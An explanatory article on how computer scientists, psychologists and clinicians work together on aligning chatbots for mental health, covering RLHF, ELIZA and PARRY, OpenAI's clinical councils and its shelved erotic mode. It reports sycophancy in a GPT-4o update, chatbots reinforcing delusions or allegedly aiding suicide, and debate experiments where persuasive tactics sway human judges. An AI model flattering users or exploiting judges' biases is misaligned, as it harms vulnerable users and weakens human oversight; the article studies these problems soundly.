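# Collaboration between computer scientists, psychologists and clinicians in AI alignment

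## Who works together on aligning language models, and how did this begin?

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour fit what people need and value, even when this differs from what they ask for or enjoy. For example, someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them may like a chatbot that agrees, but be worse off for it.

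Computer scientists do most of this work, but companies and universities now also bring in research psychologists and clinicians. Research psychologists study thought, emotion and behaviour, usually by experiment. Clinicians, such as psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and physicians, are licensed to treat patients. Both groups help decide how a model should respond to people and test whether it responds that way.

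Most of the evidence about this joint work comes from mental health, where the three professions have worked together most closely. One reason is that clinicians identify and treat mental health conditions largely through language, as Malgaroli, Schultebraucks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models for the mental health community*. Another is that the first famous chatbot imitated a psychotherapist.

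### How developers train and test a model

Training starts with predicting words in an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts a word in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. Malgaroli and colleagues liken the result to a phone's autocomplete, with billions of examples behind it. At this stage, a model can continue a message from someone in despair with a kind reply or a cruel one, because people have written plenty of both and the prediction task alone does not favour kind replies.

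Developers therefore train the model further. They may give it good answers to imitate, and they also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People cannot judge every possible answer, so developers first use the human judgements to train a smaller model, which then supplies the feedback during the large model's training. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) explains the method to clinicians in roughly these terms and suggests that clinicians could build the sets of examples and ratings it depends on.

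People's preferences are an unreliable guide when the pleasant answer is harmful. Companies therefore also write a behaviour policy, which describes how a model should respond, and use it in training and testing. OpenAI calls its general policy the Model Spec and its detailed guides to sensitive conversations "taxonomies". According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company revised the Model Spec to state more explicitly that, among other goals, the model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress.

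Developers then test the model by giving it messages or whole conversations and grading its answers. The grader can be a human expert or an automated judge, a second language model that usually follows a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with weights. Testers can also have the model talk with a simulated user, another language model instructed to play a person with a given history and state of mind. OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to go wrong, so a failure rate on such a test does not describe ordinary use. The company also measures real conversations after release and uses the findings in the next round of definitions, training and tests.

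Clinicians can contribute at almost any of these points. Those who worked with OpenAI in 2025 wrote ideal answers for the system to learn from, rated the safety of its replies, analysed responses and advised on the general approach.

### What each profession counts as evidence

Computer scientists learn to build and measure systems. Their usual evidence is a score on a test that colleagues can rerun, on thousands of cases if necessary, to see whether a new version of a system beats the last. Research psychologists want to know whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. They put more trust in controlled experiments, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and compare how they think, feel or act. Clinicians learn to assess and treat individual patients, whose histories matter and who may leave out the most important fact. They reason from cases in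 daily practice, but judge a treatment as a whole by trials and patient outcomes.

These are tendencies, and many people fit more than one. Many clinical psychologists run experiments, and Stade and colleagues came from departments of psychology, psychiatry, computer science and sociology. But the differences have practical consequences. A software company can easily count how long people use an app and how many return. Stade and colleagues argue that these measures of engagement are not enough, because a model that optimises for them could keep its users without relieving any suffering. They want developers to look at symptoms, daily functioning, well-being and adverse events. Exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear, has strong support as a treatment for anxiety, yet popular anxiety apps rarely include it. Stade and colleagues suspect that developers worry it will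 put users off, or fear legal trouble if an exercise goes badly.

Clinical experience also changes how one weighs mistakes. Stade and colleagues would call it unacceptable for a model to miss a mention of suicide, but tolerable for it to get the name of a patient's partner wrong. A plain average over test answers counts each as one error. They also warn against holding a program to a standard of perfection that human therapists do not meet.

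### ELIZA, PARRY and the quarrel over computer therapy

The collaboration predates language models and even the first chatbot. In 1963 the programmer Joseph Weizenbaum published SLIP, a set of programming tools he had designed partly for behavioural scientists, and he thanked a Stanford psychiatrist, Kenneth Colby, for continuing advice and support. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) traces how this work led to ELIZA, the conversation program that Weizenbaum wrote with SLIP at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By Shrager's account, Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation with a machine, not a therapist.

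ELIZA rearranged the user's own words without processing their meaning. It scanned each typed sentence for keywords, prioritized the higher-ranked ones, used a template to split the sentence, and put the pieces into a stock reply. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, gives the example "It seems that you hate me". The template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This isolates "hate", and the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

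The rules for each style of conversation were in a separate script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because it hides ignorance. If a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, rather than that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. DOCTOR's users likewise supplied most of the understanding themselves.

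*Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum recalled being startled at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He later wrote that even brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* recounts.

Colby saw an opportunity in the same behaviour. In February 1966, a month after the ELIZA paper, he and two co-authors published *A computer method of psychotherapy*. One passage, which the digital mental health network eMHIC quotes, held out the prospect of a computer system handling several hundred patients an hour, with human therapists helping to design and run it. The writer Pamela McCorduck, who worked at Stanford at the time, describes the falling-out that followed. According to McCorduck (2020), in *The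 Promise of the Doctor Program*, part of it concerned credit. Weizenbaum accused Colby of copying ELIZA, while Colby replied that he had added real, if primitive, psychiatric skill. (McCorduck sided with Colby and made an enemy of Weizenbaum, so hers is not a neutral account.)

The other part of the quarrel has lasted longer. Patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month at best, and Colby held that a machine was surely better than no help at all. Weizenbaum held that people, not machines, should listen to other people's troubles, even if Colby's program worked. Colby's claim is about outcomes. It is true only if the program leaves patients better off than no help would, and a user's absorption in the conversation cannot establish that. Weizenbaum's objection is moral, so no trial result could overturn it.

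Colby's next well-known program, PARRY, simulated a patient with paranoia and was based on a psychiatric theory. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the program classified each of the interviewer's remarks as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It used three numbers to represent anger, fear and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. The program then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences, according to the topic and the three numbers.

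In a test of the program, eight psychiatrists interviewed both it and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf then sent paired transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the patient. Of the 41 who answered, 21 chose correctly. Since psychiatrists might not know enough about programs to recognize one, the researchers also sent the same pairs to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who answered, 32 were right, so both groups did about as well as random guessing.

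That is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 41 replies, the true success rate among psychiatrists could have been anywhere from about 36% to 66%, so the test might well have missed a modest ability to spot the program. Paranoia can also hide a program's poor comprehension. When PARRY was asked why people stared at it and replied "What about my looks?", a reader could take the reply for suspicion when the program might just have misunderstood the question. Colby and Hilf thought the ideal judges might be experts in both psychiatry and computer science, and they expected their program to fail if such judges could question it directly.

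### From a proposal to an emergency

*A Suite of Mobile Conversational Agents for Daily Stress Management (Popbots)* notes that few mental health chatbots followed for decades. Newer ones such as Woebot took users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. People wrote Woebot's content in advance and fixed rules selected it, so the program was predictable but handled unexpected input poorly. Language models removed that limitation but are much less predictable.

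Two AI researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, called for social scientists in AI safety in 2019. The 2024 proposal by Stade and colleagues made a more specific case for clinicians. They argued that the people who normally design AI products for therapy lack clinical experience, and that treatment manuals cannot make up for this because they do not explain how to adapt a therapy to a particular patient. They proposed automating therapy in stages, by analogy with self-driving cars. In treating insomnia, a model might first just collect a patient's sleep diary, later draft a sleep schedule for a therapist to check and correct, and finally deliver the whole treatment without a therapist's oversight. They left open whether anyone should take that last step. Evaluation would begin with safety before moving to whether patients accept the treatment and whether it works.

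The proposal concerned models built for therapy, while the public was using general-purpose chatbots without a therapist's oversight. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports survey estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use them for mental health, although some of those surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that in a 2026 American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists, 35% said they had patients who used AI as an additional therapist.

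Reports of serious harm accumulated in 2025. *AI Induced Psychosis*, an American Psychiatric Association special report in Psychiatric News, described accounts of escalating paranoia, psychosis, suicidality and, in the most extreme cases, violence among a small and highly vulnerable group of users. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleged that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. Seven more suits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions. The claims in the lawsuits were allegations, and the psychiatric evidence at the time consisted of case reports and simulated conversations.

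Better evidence on delusions arrived in October 2026. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, who had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that they found few such cases, and *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of them involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This could mean that chatbots help push vulnerable people into illness, or that people turn to a chatbot because they are falling ill and do not yet know it. These explanations are hard to distinguish using medical records.

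A rare problem can still involve a great many people when the product is this widely used. In October 2025, in the announcement that it had retrained ChatGPT with clinicians' help, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. (The announcement did not mention the Raine lawsuit, though it came two months later.) That month Tech.eu reported a figure of more than 800 million weekly users from Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The calculation is short:

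0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* from September 2026. The same share of that number would be 1.8 million, but there is no good reason to assume the share has stayed the same.

The company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups can overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together.

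All of these figures are OpenAI's own estimates of rare events, and the company warned that small changes in method could alter them considerably. For example, if a detection system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had shown no sign of suicidal intent, those false alarms would amount to about 0.1% of all users, two thirds of the published figure. A detector can also miss veiled remarks, and it cannot identify users in danger who never raise the subject.

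## Why can computer scientists not do this alone?

There are four arguments for bringing other disciplines into alignment. The first is that programming skill cannot settle some of the questions involved. For example, OpenAI could not estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis until someone had decided what counts as a sign. The second is that people's approval of an answer is a poor guide to whether it helps them. The third is that a model picks up the biases of the people who grade it. The fourth is that the clinical professions already have ways of holding their members accountable for serving patients' interests. All four arguments have weak points, and there is a reasonable case that developers need less outside help than people in other disciplines think.

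### Approval is not benefit

RLHF gets from people's choices to a model's behaviour by way of a short formula. The smaller model that learns from human judgements, known as a reward model, gives each answer a score. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), sets out the usual assumption about how the scores of two answers, rA and rB, relate to the choice between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

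P is the probability that a rater picks A, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The training program adjusts the scores until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Imagine a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks, for the fifth time that evening, whether they could have run someone over on the way home without noticing. Reply A tells them that they certainly did not and can relax. Reply B is kind about the fear but points out that they have asked before, and that another answer will not settle it for long. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A. The formula fits this exactly when exp(rA − rB) equals 0.7/0.3, so:

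rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Further training then makes the large model more likely to write replies like A. A clinician treating compulsive reassurance-seeking would choose B, because reassurance relieves the anxiety for a while but strengthens the urge to ask again. The calculation doesn't include this effect. The difference would also have been 0.85 if 70% of raters had preferred a reply that helped the user.

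Adding a few clinicians to the pool of raters barely helps. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A, and five clinicians join them and all choose B, the difference falls to ln(70/35), or about 0.69, and A still wins. Reversing the result would take more than forty clinicians. Developers can solve this by giving expert judgements more weight or by writing the clinicians' reasoning into the behaviour policy, but in doing either they accept that they need clinicians' expertise.

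That example is invented, but an experiment shows the same gap between approval and benefit. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from feedback given straight after each conversation, and the other from feedback given after the evaluator had also seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A larger language model stood in for the human evaluators during training. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other. They had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products met it.

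Right after the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether they had bought what they needed, their rating of the assistant trained on immediate feedback dropped to 2.65, while their rating of the other stayed almost the same, at 3.71. The researchers counted choosing to return the item as regret, and the regret rate was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second.

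So even in a simple task, what people approve of can differ from what benefits them. But the study's remedy was technical, which counts against the conclusion that developers need clinicians. It worked because a television either has 8K resolution or does not. To apply it to the user with the driving fear, someone would have to simulate months of an illness and decide which outcome is good. Kirk and Summerfield's *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* describes the general difficulty as balancing immediate well-being with long-term autonomy.

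In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that the new version fawned on them. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists several changes that may have contributed to it, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the company wrote that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had sensed before the launch that the model was slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, good ratings from users persuaded OpenAI to release it anyway. The company later withdrew the update.

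### Deciding what to measure

The GPT-4o testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but none that explicitly mentioned sycophancy. They had a hunch that something was wrong but no category for it, so a favourable number could easily outweigh their concern.

General statements of principle do not give computer scientists enough guidance. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world. They found that some were too vague to guide development, others covered only technical problems engineers already knew how to study, and some conflicted with one another. A tester who knows only that a model should promote human dignity cannot tell whether a given answer passes.

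Even a rule such as "The model must not reinforce a delusion" leaves unclear which replies it forbids. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are sending signals through his radiator and that he can no longer sleep. The model could say that this sounds frightening, ask what the signals are like, suggest that he record them, or tell him that it is not happening. A sentence that expresses sympathy for his fear can easily also convey agreement with his explanation. A psychiatrist would ask for details to assess him, but the same questions from a chatbot, night after night, might help him build up the belief. Suggesting that he record the signals is practical and friendly, but it treats the belief as probably true.

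The measured failure rate depends on how failure is defined. Say that out of 100 answers, 4 agree with the man outright and another 12 help him act on his belief. The failure rate is 4% on a narrow definition and 16% on a broad one, and a company could report a fourfold improvement just by switching from the broad definition to the narrow one. Research psychologists know how to check whether a test measures the quality it is named after, which they call construct validity, and clinicians know which distinctions make a difference to a patient.

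Textbooks define a delusion roughly as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence and that their culture does not share. A computer scientist can read that definition as well as anyone, but it does not specify which chatbot replies reinforce a delusion. Someone with relevant knowledge must define that and defend the definition. The definition may still be wrong, because even clinicians are partly guessing. Their experience comes from conversations between people, and they often disagree when they grade the same answers.

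### People as judges

AI developers also rely on people's judgments about values, and people make systematic mistakes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers have to learn them by asking people many questions. If people always answered reliably, only the machine learning problem would remain. But people have biases and limited knowledge and reasoning ability, and different ways of asking can bring out different biases. A model that learns from the answers learns these errors along with the values.

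People find it harder to judge a model's answers when the model knows more than they do. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training reinforces whatever wins. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Irving and Askell expected the results to depend on the judges. People who drop a mistake once someone points it out could reach answers they would not have found alone. But if judges enjoy hearing their prejudices confirmed, debate would train models to confirm them. Irving and Askell suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, but they called this only an intuition and did not know which side of it most people fall on.

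The models of 2019 could not sustain a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played every role. When they announced the paper, they invited social scientists to apply for full-time research jobs at OpenAI. In one of their own informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson sided with the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not realize this and correct the mistake.

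Researchers have since tested debate with human judges and real models, and the results are mixed. In early experiments, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In later ones, debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that debate also helped more than a single adviser on disputed factual claims, and that it helped people with mainstream beliefs most.

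The largest recent experiment in favour of debate is reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. Those who then read a debate between two copies of a model improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who instead talked to a single adviser, meant to resemble ordinary human feedback, went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce. The gain from debate is real but modest, given that guessing would yield 50%. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have subject experts check them.

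*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can outweigh substance by having 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a way designed to exploit a known bias, such as by using more jargon or speaking for longer. Sometimes this side accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the strength of the case. The style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right, and only 30% of people could tell which side had used it. Speaking order also affected verdicts, with people right 63% of the time when the truthful side went first and 41% when it went second.

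This shows that people are susceptible to such tactics. It provides little evidence of how often a model would come to use them, because Liu and colleagues told the models what to do and kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge.

Professionals can be biased too, so developers should not assume that they would make better raters than ordinary people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists experiments in which jurors and professional magistrates showed confirmation bias, anchoring on an early number, and sensitivity to how a question was framed. Those experiments concern courts, but there is no obvious reason why a clinical licence would offer better protection. Psychologists do have practice in designing procedures that reduce the effects of bias, such as varying the order of speakers or combining several judgements. When Carro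 and colleagues pooled people's verdicts and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%.

This work does not require a psychologist. Carro's co-authors included people from computing departments, a neuroscience laboratory and a brain institute. A computer scientist can learn the necessary method or work with someone who has.

Irving returned to the subject in 2026 as a co-author of *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al.), which lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Another is that people have limited attention, while models produce more and more output to check. A third is that people hold different values and disagree about them, and better experimental design will not change that.

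### Codes, training and supervision

Therapists are fallible too, and patients trust them partly because they are bound by ethical codes, trained for years and supervised. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, July 2026) proposes a counterpart in AI to each of these. An explicit statement of a model's values corresponds to the ethical codes, the model's training to the clinician's, and monitoring after release to clinical supervision, in which someone else regularly reviews a therapist's work.

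Williams and colleagues consider AI companies' published value statements inadequate. The statements mention users' well-being, but not that a model should withhold reassurance when it would feed avoidance, or gently question a distorted belief. They want a "clinical constitution" that mental health professionals would help write together with people who have lived with mental illness. It would allow for a range of therapeutic approaches, since good care isn't limited to one school of therapy.

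The text that models learn from contains stigmatizing attitudes to conditions such as schizophrenia and addiction. Later in training, one model often grades another's answers against a written set of values, called a constitution, and a reward model learns to imitate the grades. Each stage is a proxy for the one before, so even a well-written constitution can lose its meaning without any outsider noticing.

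AI companies mainly watch for acute danger, especially talk of suicide. A therapist's supervisor would also want to know whether a patient has become more dependent or stopped seeing friends over several months. A model can contribute to such changes without writing any message that a filter would catch. Standard tests of models grade one answer or one conversation, whereas clinicians are used to thinking about changes over months.

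The analogy with clinical supervision has limits. A supervisor discusses a few dozen patients at most, whereas a popular chatbot has far more conversations than any group of clinicians could read, so software would have to choose which ones they see. Following a user from month to month also means that a company stores and analyses some of that person's most private writing. Human standards may not transfer to AI either. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies showing that people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike. For example, "I was worried about you" can be an act of care when a therapist says it but may be misleading when a model does.

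Williams and colleagues want regulators to ask developers for an argument that a system's values, training and monitoring together make good outcomes likely. They call this alignment plausibility, after biological plausibility, the argument that a treatment works through a credible mechanism. They also ask for evidence from before and after release. This evidence is needed because plausible treatments can fail. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which made biological sense, but a trial in the late 1980s found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. *Alignment Plausibility* does not test any models, so its argument is plausible but unproven so far.

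### The case against

The most serious objection to involving clinicians is that models are already trained on textbooks, treatment manuals, research papers and patients' own accounts, so a developer can ask a model what reinforces a compulsion. The five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges picked the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time before seeing any debate. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged debates with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human participants. If models can supply more knowledge than the raters, and perhaps more than many clinicians, it is not obvious why anyone should pay clinicians to take part.

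A model can have knowledge without acting on it. Carro and colleagues instructed some of their AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% without such instructions to 13% with them, and to 8% after it read the debate. The researchers point out that the model may just have been following instructions, but that is not very reassuring, because it also takes instructions from users. Similarly, OpenAI's explanation for the flattering version of GPT-4o is about rewards, not about anything the model had forgotten.

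Somebody also has to check the model's work. If a model writes the definition, answers the user and grades the answer, its mistakes can be consistent with one another, so it would be unwise to treat that consistency as evidence of safety.

The objection therefore holds against consulting clinicians just for facts, and it will get stronger as models improve. But computer scientists still need independent people who can tell when a model's clinical judgement is wrong.

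A second objection is that the professions have interests of their own. Therapists who help to write a behaviour policy are helping to regulate a competitor. They may sincerely favour a rule that sends every distressed user to a professional. The rule does therapists no harm, but it leaves a user who cannot afford treatment with only a phone number. Colby made this point about the state hospitals in the 1960s. Clinicians paid by a company have the opposite incentive, to approve what the company wants to release. But computer scientists at a company that profits from use have interests too, so the objection cannot justify leaving the decision to them. It is a good reason to publish who advised and who paid, and to ask for evidence when an expert recommends involving more experts.

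The objection about cultural variation is harder to answer. A widow who hears her dead husband's voice may be ill by the standards of one community and grieving normally by those of another. The clinical definition of a delusion allows for a person's culture, and good clinicians ask about it. But a panel can only allow for what its members know, and a chatbot has users nearly everywhere. Williams and colleagues accept the objection and ask for values that suit the people a system serves. That leaves open how a company would do this for hundreds of communities at once, and who would speak for each. For now, the objection holds against any panel from one or two countries if a company applies its advice worldwide.

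The last objection is that even a perfectly informed and impartial panel of clinicians would not speak for users' values. When a therapist withholds reassurance from a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the patient has usually agreed to the treatment and knows why it is unpleasant. A chatbot's user has only asked a question. They may not have the disorder, or they may have it and prefer immediate relief to a course of therapy. Irving and Askell expected people to keep disagreeing about values even after ideal reflection, and suggested that an AI system could usually do nothing until people had deliberated further. That does not work when a user is in distress and cannot wait, because withholding a reply also affects them.

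Clinicians can argue that they know more than anyone else about how an AI's reply is likely to affect a user, and they deserve to be heard on that. They can say with some authority, for example, that a reassuring reply tonight will probably lead to more checking next week. But clinical training gives them no special authority to decide whether an adult who wants that comfort should get it anyway. Users, including those who have lived through the illness, have at least as good a claim to a say in that decision.

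## What forms does the collaboration take, and who makes the decisions?

Clinicians and research psychologists work on language models as employees, contractors or advisers to the companies that develop them, or independently of those companies. The arrangement affects how early they learn of a plan and whether the public learns their opinion of it. Whatever the arrangement, the company nearly always decides what to release. Public evidence suggests that experts have had much more influence over how a company builds something it already wants to build than over whether it goes ahead.

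### Six working arrangements

The table gives the usual position. Contracts differ, and companies seldom publish them.

| Arrangement | When the experts enter | What data they see | Who pays | May they publish? | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists on a company's staff | From the first plans until after release | Internal tests and, within privacy rules, records of real use | The company | With the company's approval | Only if executives give them that authority |
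| Network of clinicians | When the company writes policies, training examples and tests | Cases and answers the company selects | The company | Depends on the contract | No |
| Advisory council | At briefings and regular meetings, sometimes after the company has made its plans | What the company presents | The company, if it pays members at all | Depends on the agreement | No |
| Independent evaluator with a clinical working group | Usually after release, earlier if a company grants access | Models' answers to the evaluator's own tests | Donors, grants or clients | Usually, though early access may come with limits | No, but bad results can embarrass a company |
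| University team | Usually after release | Public products, volunteers' data, or data a company shares | Universities, public grants or company gifts | Yes | No |
| Research coalition | Usually after release | Surveys, volunteers' accounts and published studies | Charities and universities that support it | Yes | No |

Collaborators employed by an AI company see the most of its work. Irving and Askell were recruiting social scientists for full-time jobs at OpenAI in 2019, and in July 2025 the company told Futurism that it had hired a psychiatrist with a forensic background to study its products' effects on mental health. A specialist on staff can attend the meeting where someone first proposes a feature, and can ask for the data that would show whether the feature is going wrong. But an employee who is overruled usually cannot object publicly without leaving the company, and may not be able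 to even after leaving.

Through a network, a company can consult more kinds of clinician than it would be likely to employ. Some members of OpenAI's Global Physician Network help shape and test how the company's models respond to distress. They come from psychiatry, psychology, paediatrics and crisis intervention. However, if clinicians see only the cases a company selects, they can tell whether an answer is bad but not how often users get answers like it.

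Independent evaluators choose their own cases. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that tests AI systems, has a working group of clinicians for this purpose. Some evaluators are more independent than others, though. Djordjevic's *Between a Bot and a Hard Place* describes Brainstorm, a Stanford University mental health laboratory that has assessed the risks of AI companions and also partners with companies to design products.

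Companies sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company made that decision itself and was not overruled by clinicians. The closest thing to a public test of clinicians' and psychologists' power is a dispute over a feature that OpenAI very much wanted to release.

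### The Expert Council and the erotic mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts in psychology, psychiatry, human-computer interaction and related fields. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), their role was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. But the company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not announce whether members would see users' conversations or could publish their advice.

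Some members had already been advising OpenAI informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and OpenAI credits them with shaping the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described similar work with the council and the physician network on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In both cases the company and its advisers agreed on the goal and had to work out how to achieve it well.

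Within hours of the council's introduction, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not warned OpenAI's staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

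In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and all eight members reportedly opposed it. They expected erotic conversations to encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and minors to gain access to them. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's introduction mentions a unanimous vote, but the article itself mentions only unanimous pushback, so there may have been no formal ballot. OpenAI had already told the members that it intended to proceed despite their concerns.

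Work continued until early March, when the company postponed the launch to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It still planned to release the feature eventually. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The company said it would decide only after studying, over a longer period, how erotic conversations and attachment to a chatbot affect people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The feature still had no launch date on 6 September, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in place.

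So the council got the outcome it wanted, at least for now. But several other things were pushing the company in the same direction.

One was a training problem. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make the models produce it reliably. When the engineers trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

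Another was the system for estimating users' ages. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point it had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the number with access would be:

0.12 × 100,000,000 = 12,000,000 minors a week

Many of the 12 million would never have looked for erotica, so this is a ceiling on the number exposed, not an estimate of it. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. (Some reports give an error rate of about 10% for all users. That is a different quantity, because it can include adults whom the system took for children.)

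Some employees also warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and users neglecting real relationships. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that one senior employee left over the issue. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a small gain. They had seen Grok, a chatbot from the rival company xAI, generate sexual images of children, as Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) explains. OpenAI was also dropping what it called "side quests", and closed its video app Sora in the same week.

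The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. Android Authority attributes the decision to staff and investors and gives the council no part in it. Neither outlet witnessed the decision, but the order of events supports their accounts. OpenAI carried on after the council objected unanimously in January, and by late March it had changed its mind even though the council's advice had not changed.

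The council may still have had an indirect effect. The research that OpenAI promised concerns emotional attachment, the members' main worry. Their objection also became public after the first postponement in March and before the company shelved the feature, so it may have added to the pressure. But employees had raised much the same concern, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whose objection the executives had in mind. At most, the evidence supports the view that the council contributed to a decision it could not have brought about alone.

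This does not mean the council should have had a veto. Its members knew more than most people about dependence and teenagers' behaviour, but whether adults should have the feature despite the risk was not a clinical question. Altman's answer was "We are not the elected moral police of the world", but the council was also unelected. A less drastic reform would be for the company to publish its advisers' objection and its reply before a launch. In this case, the public learned about a January meeting from a newspaper in March.

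### Working from outside

The AI Psychological Research Coalition illustrates that outsiders can disagree with a company without its permission but have to find their own evidence.

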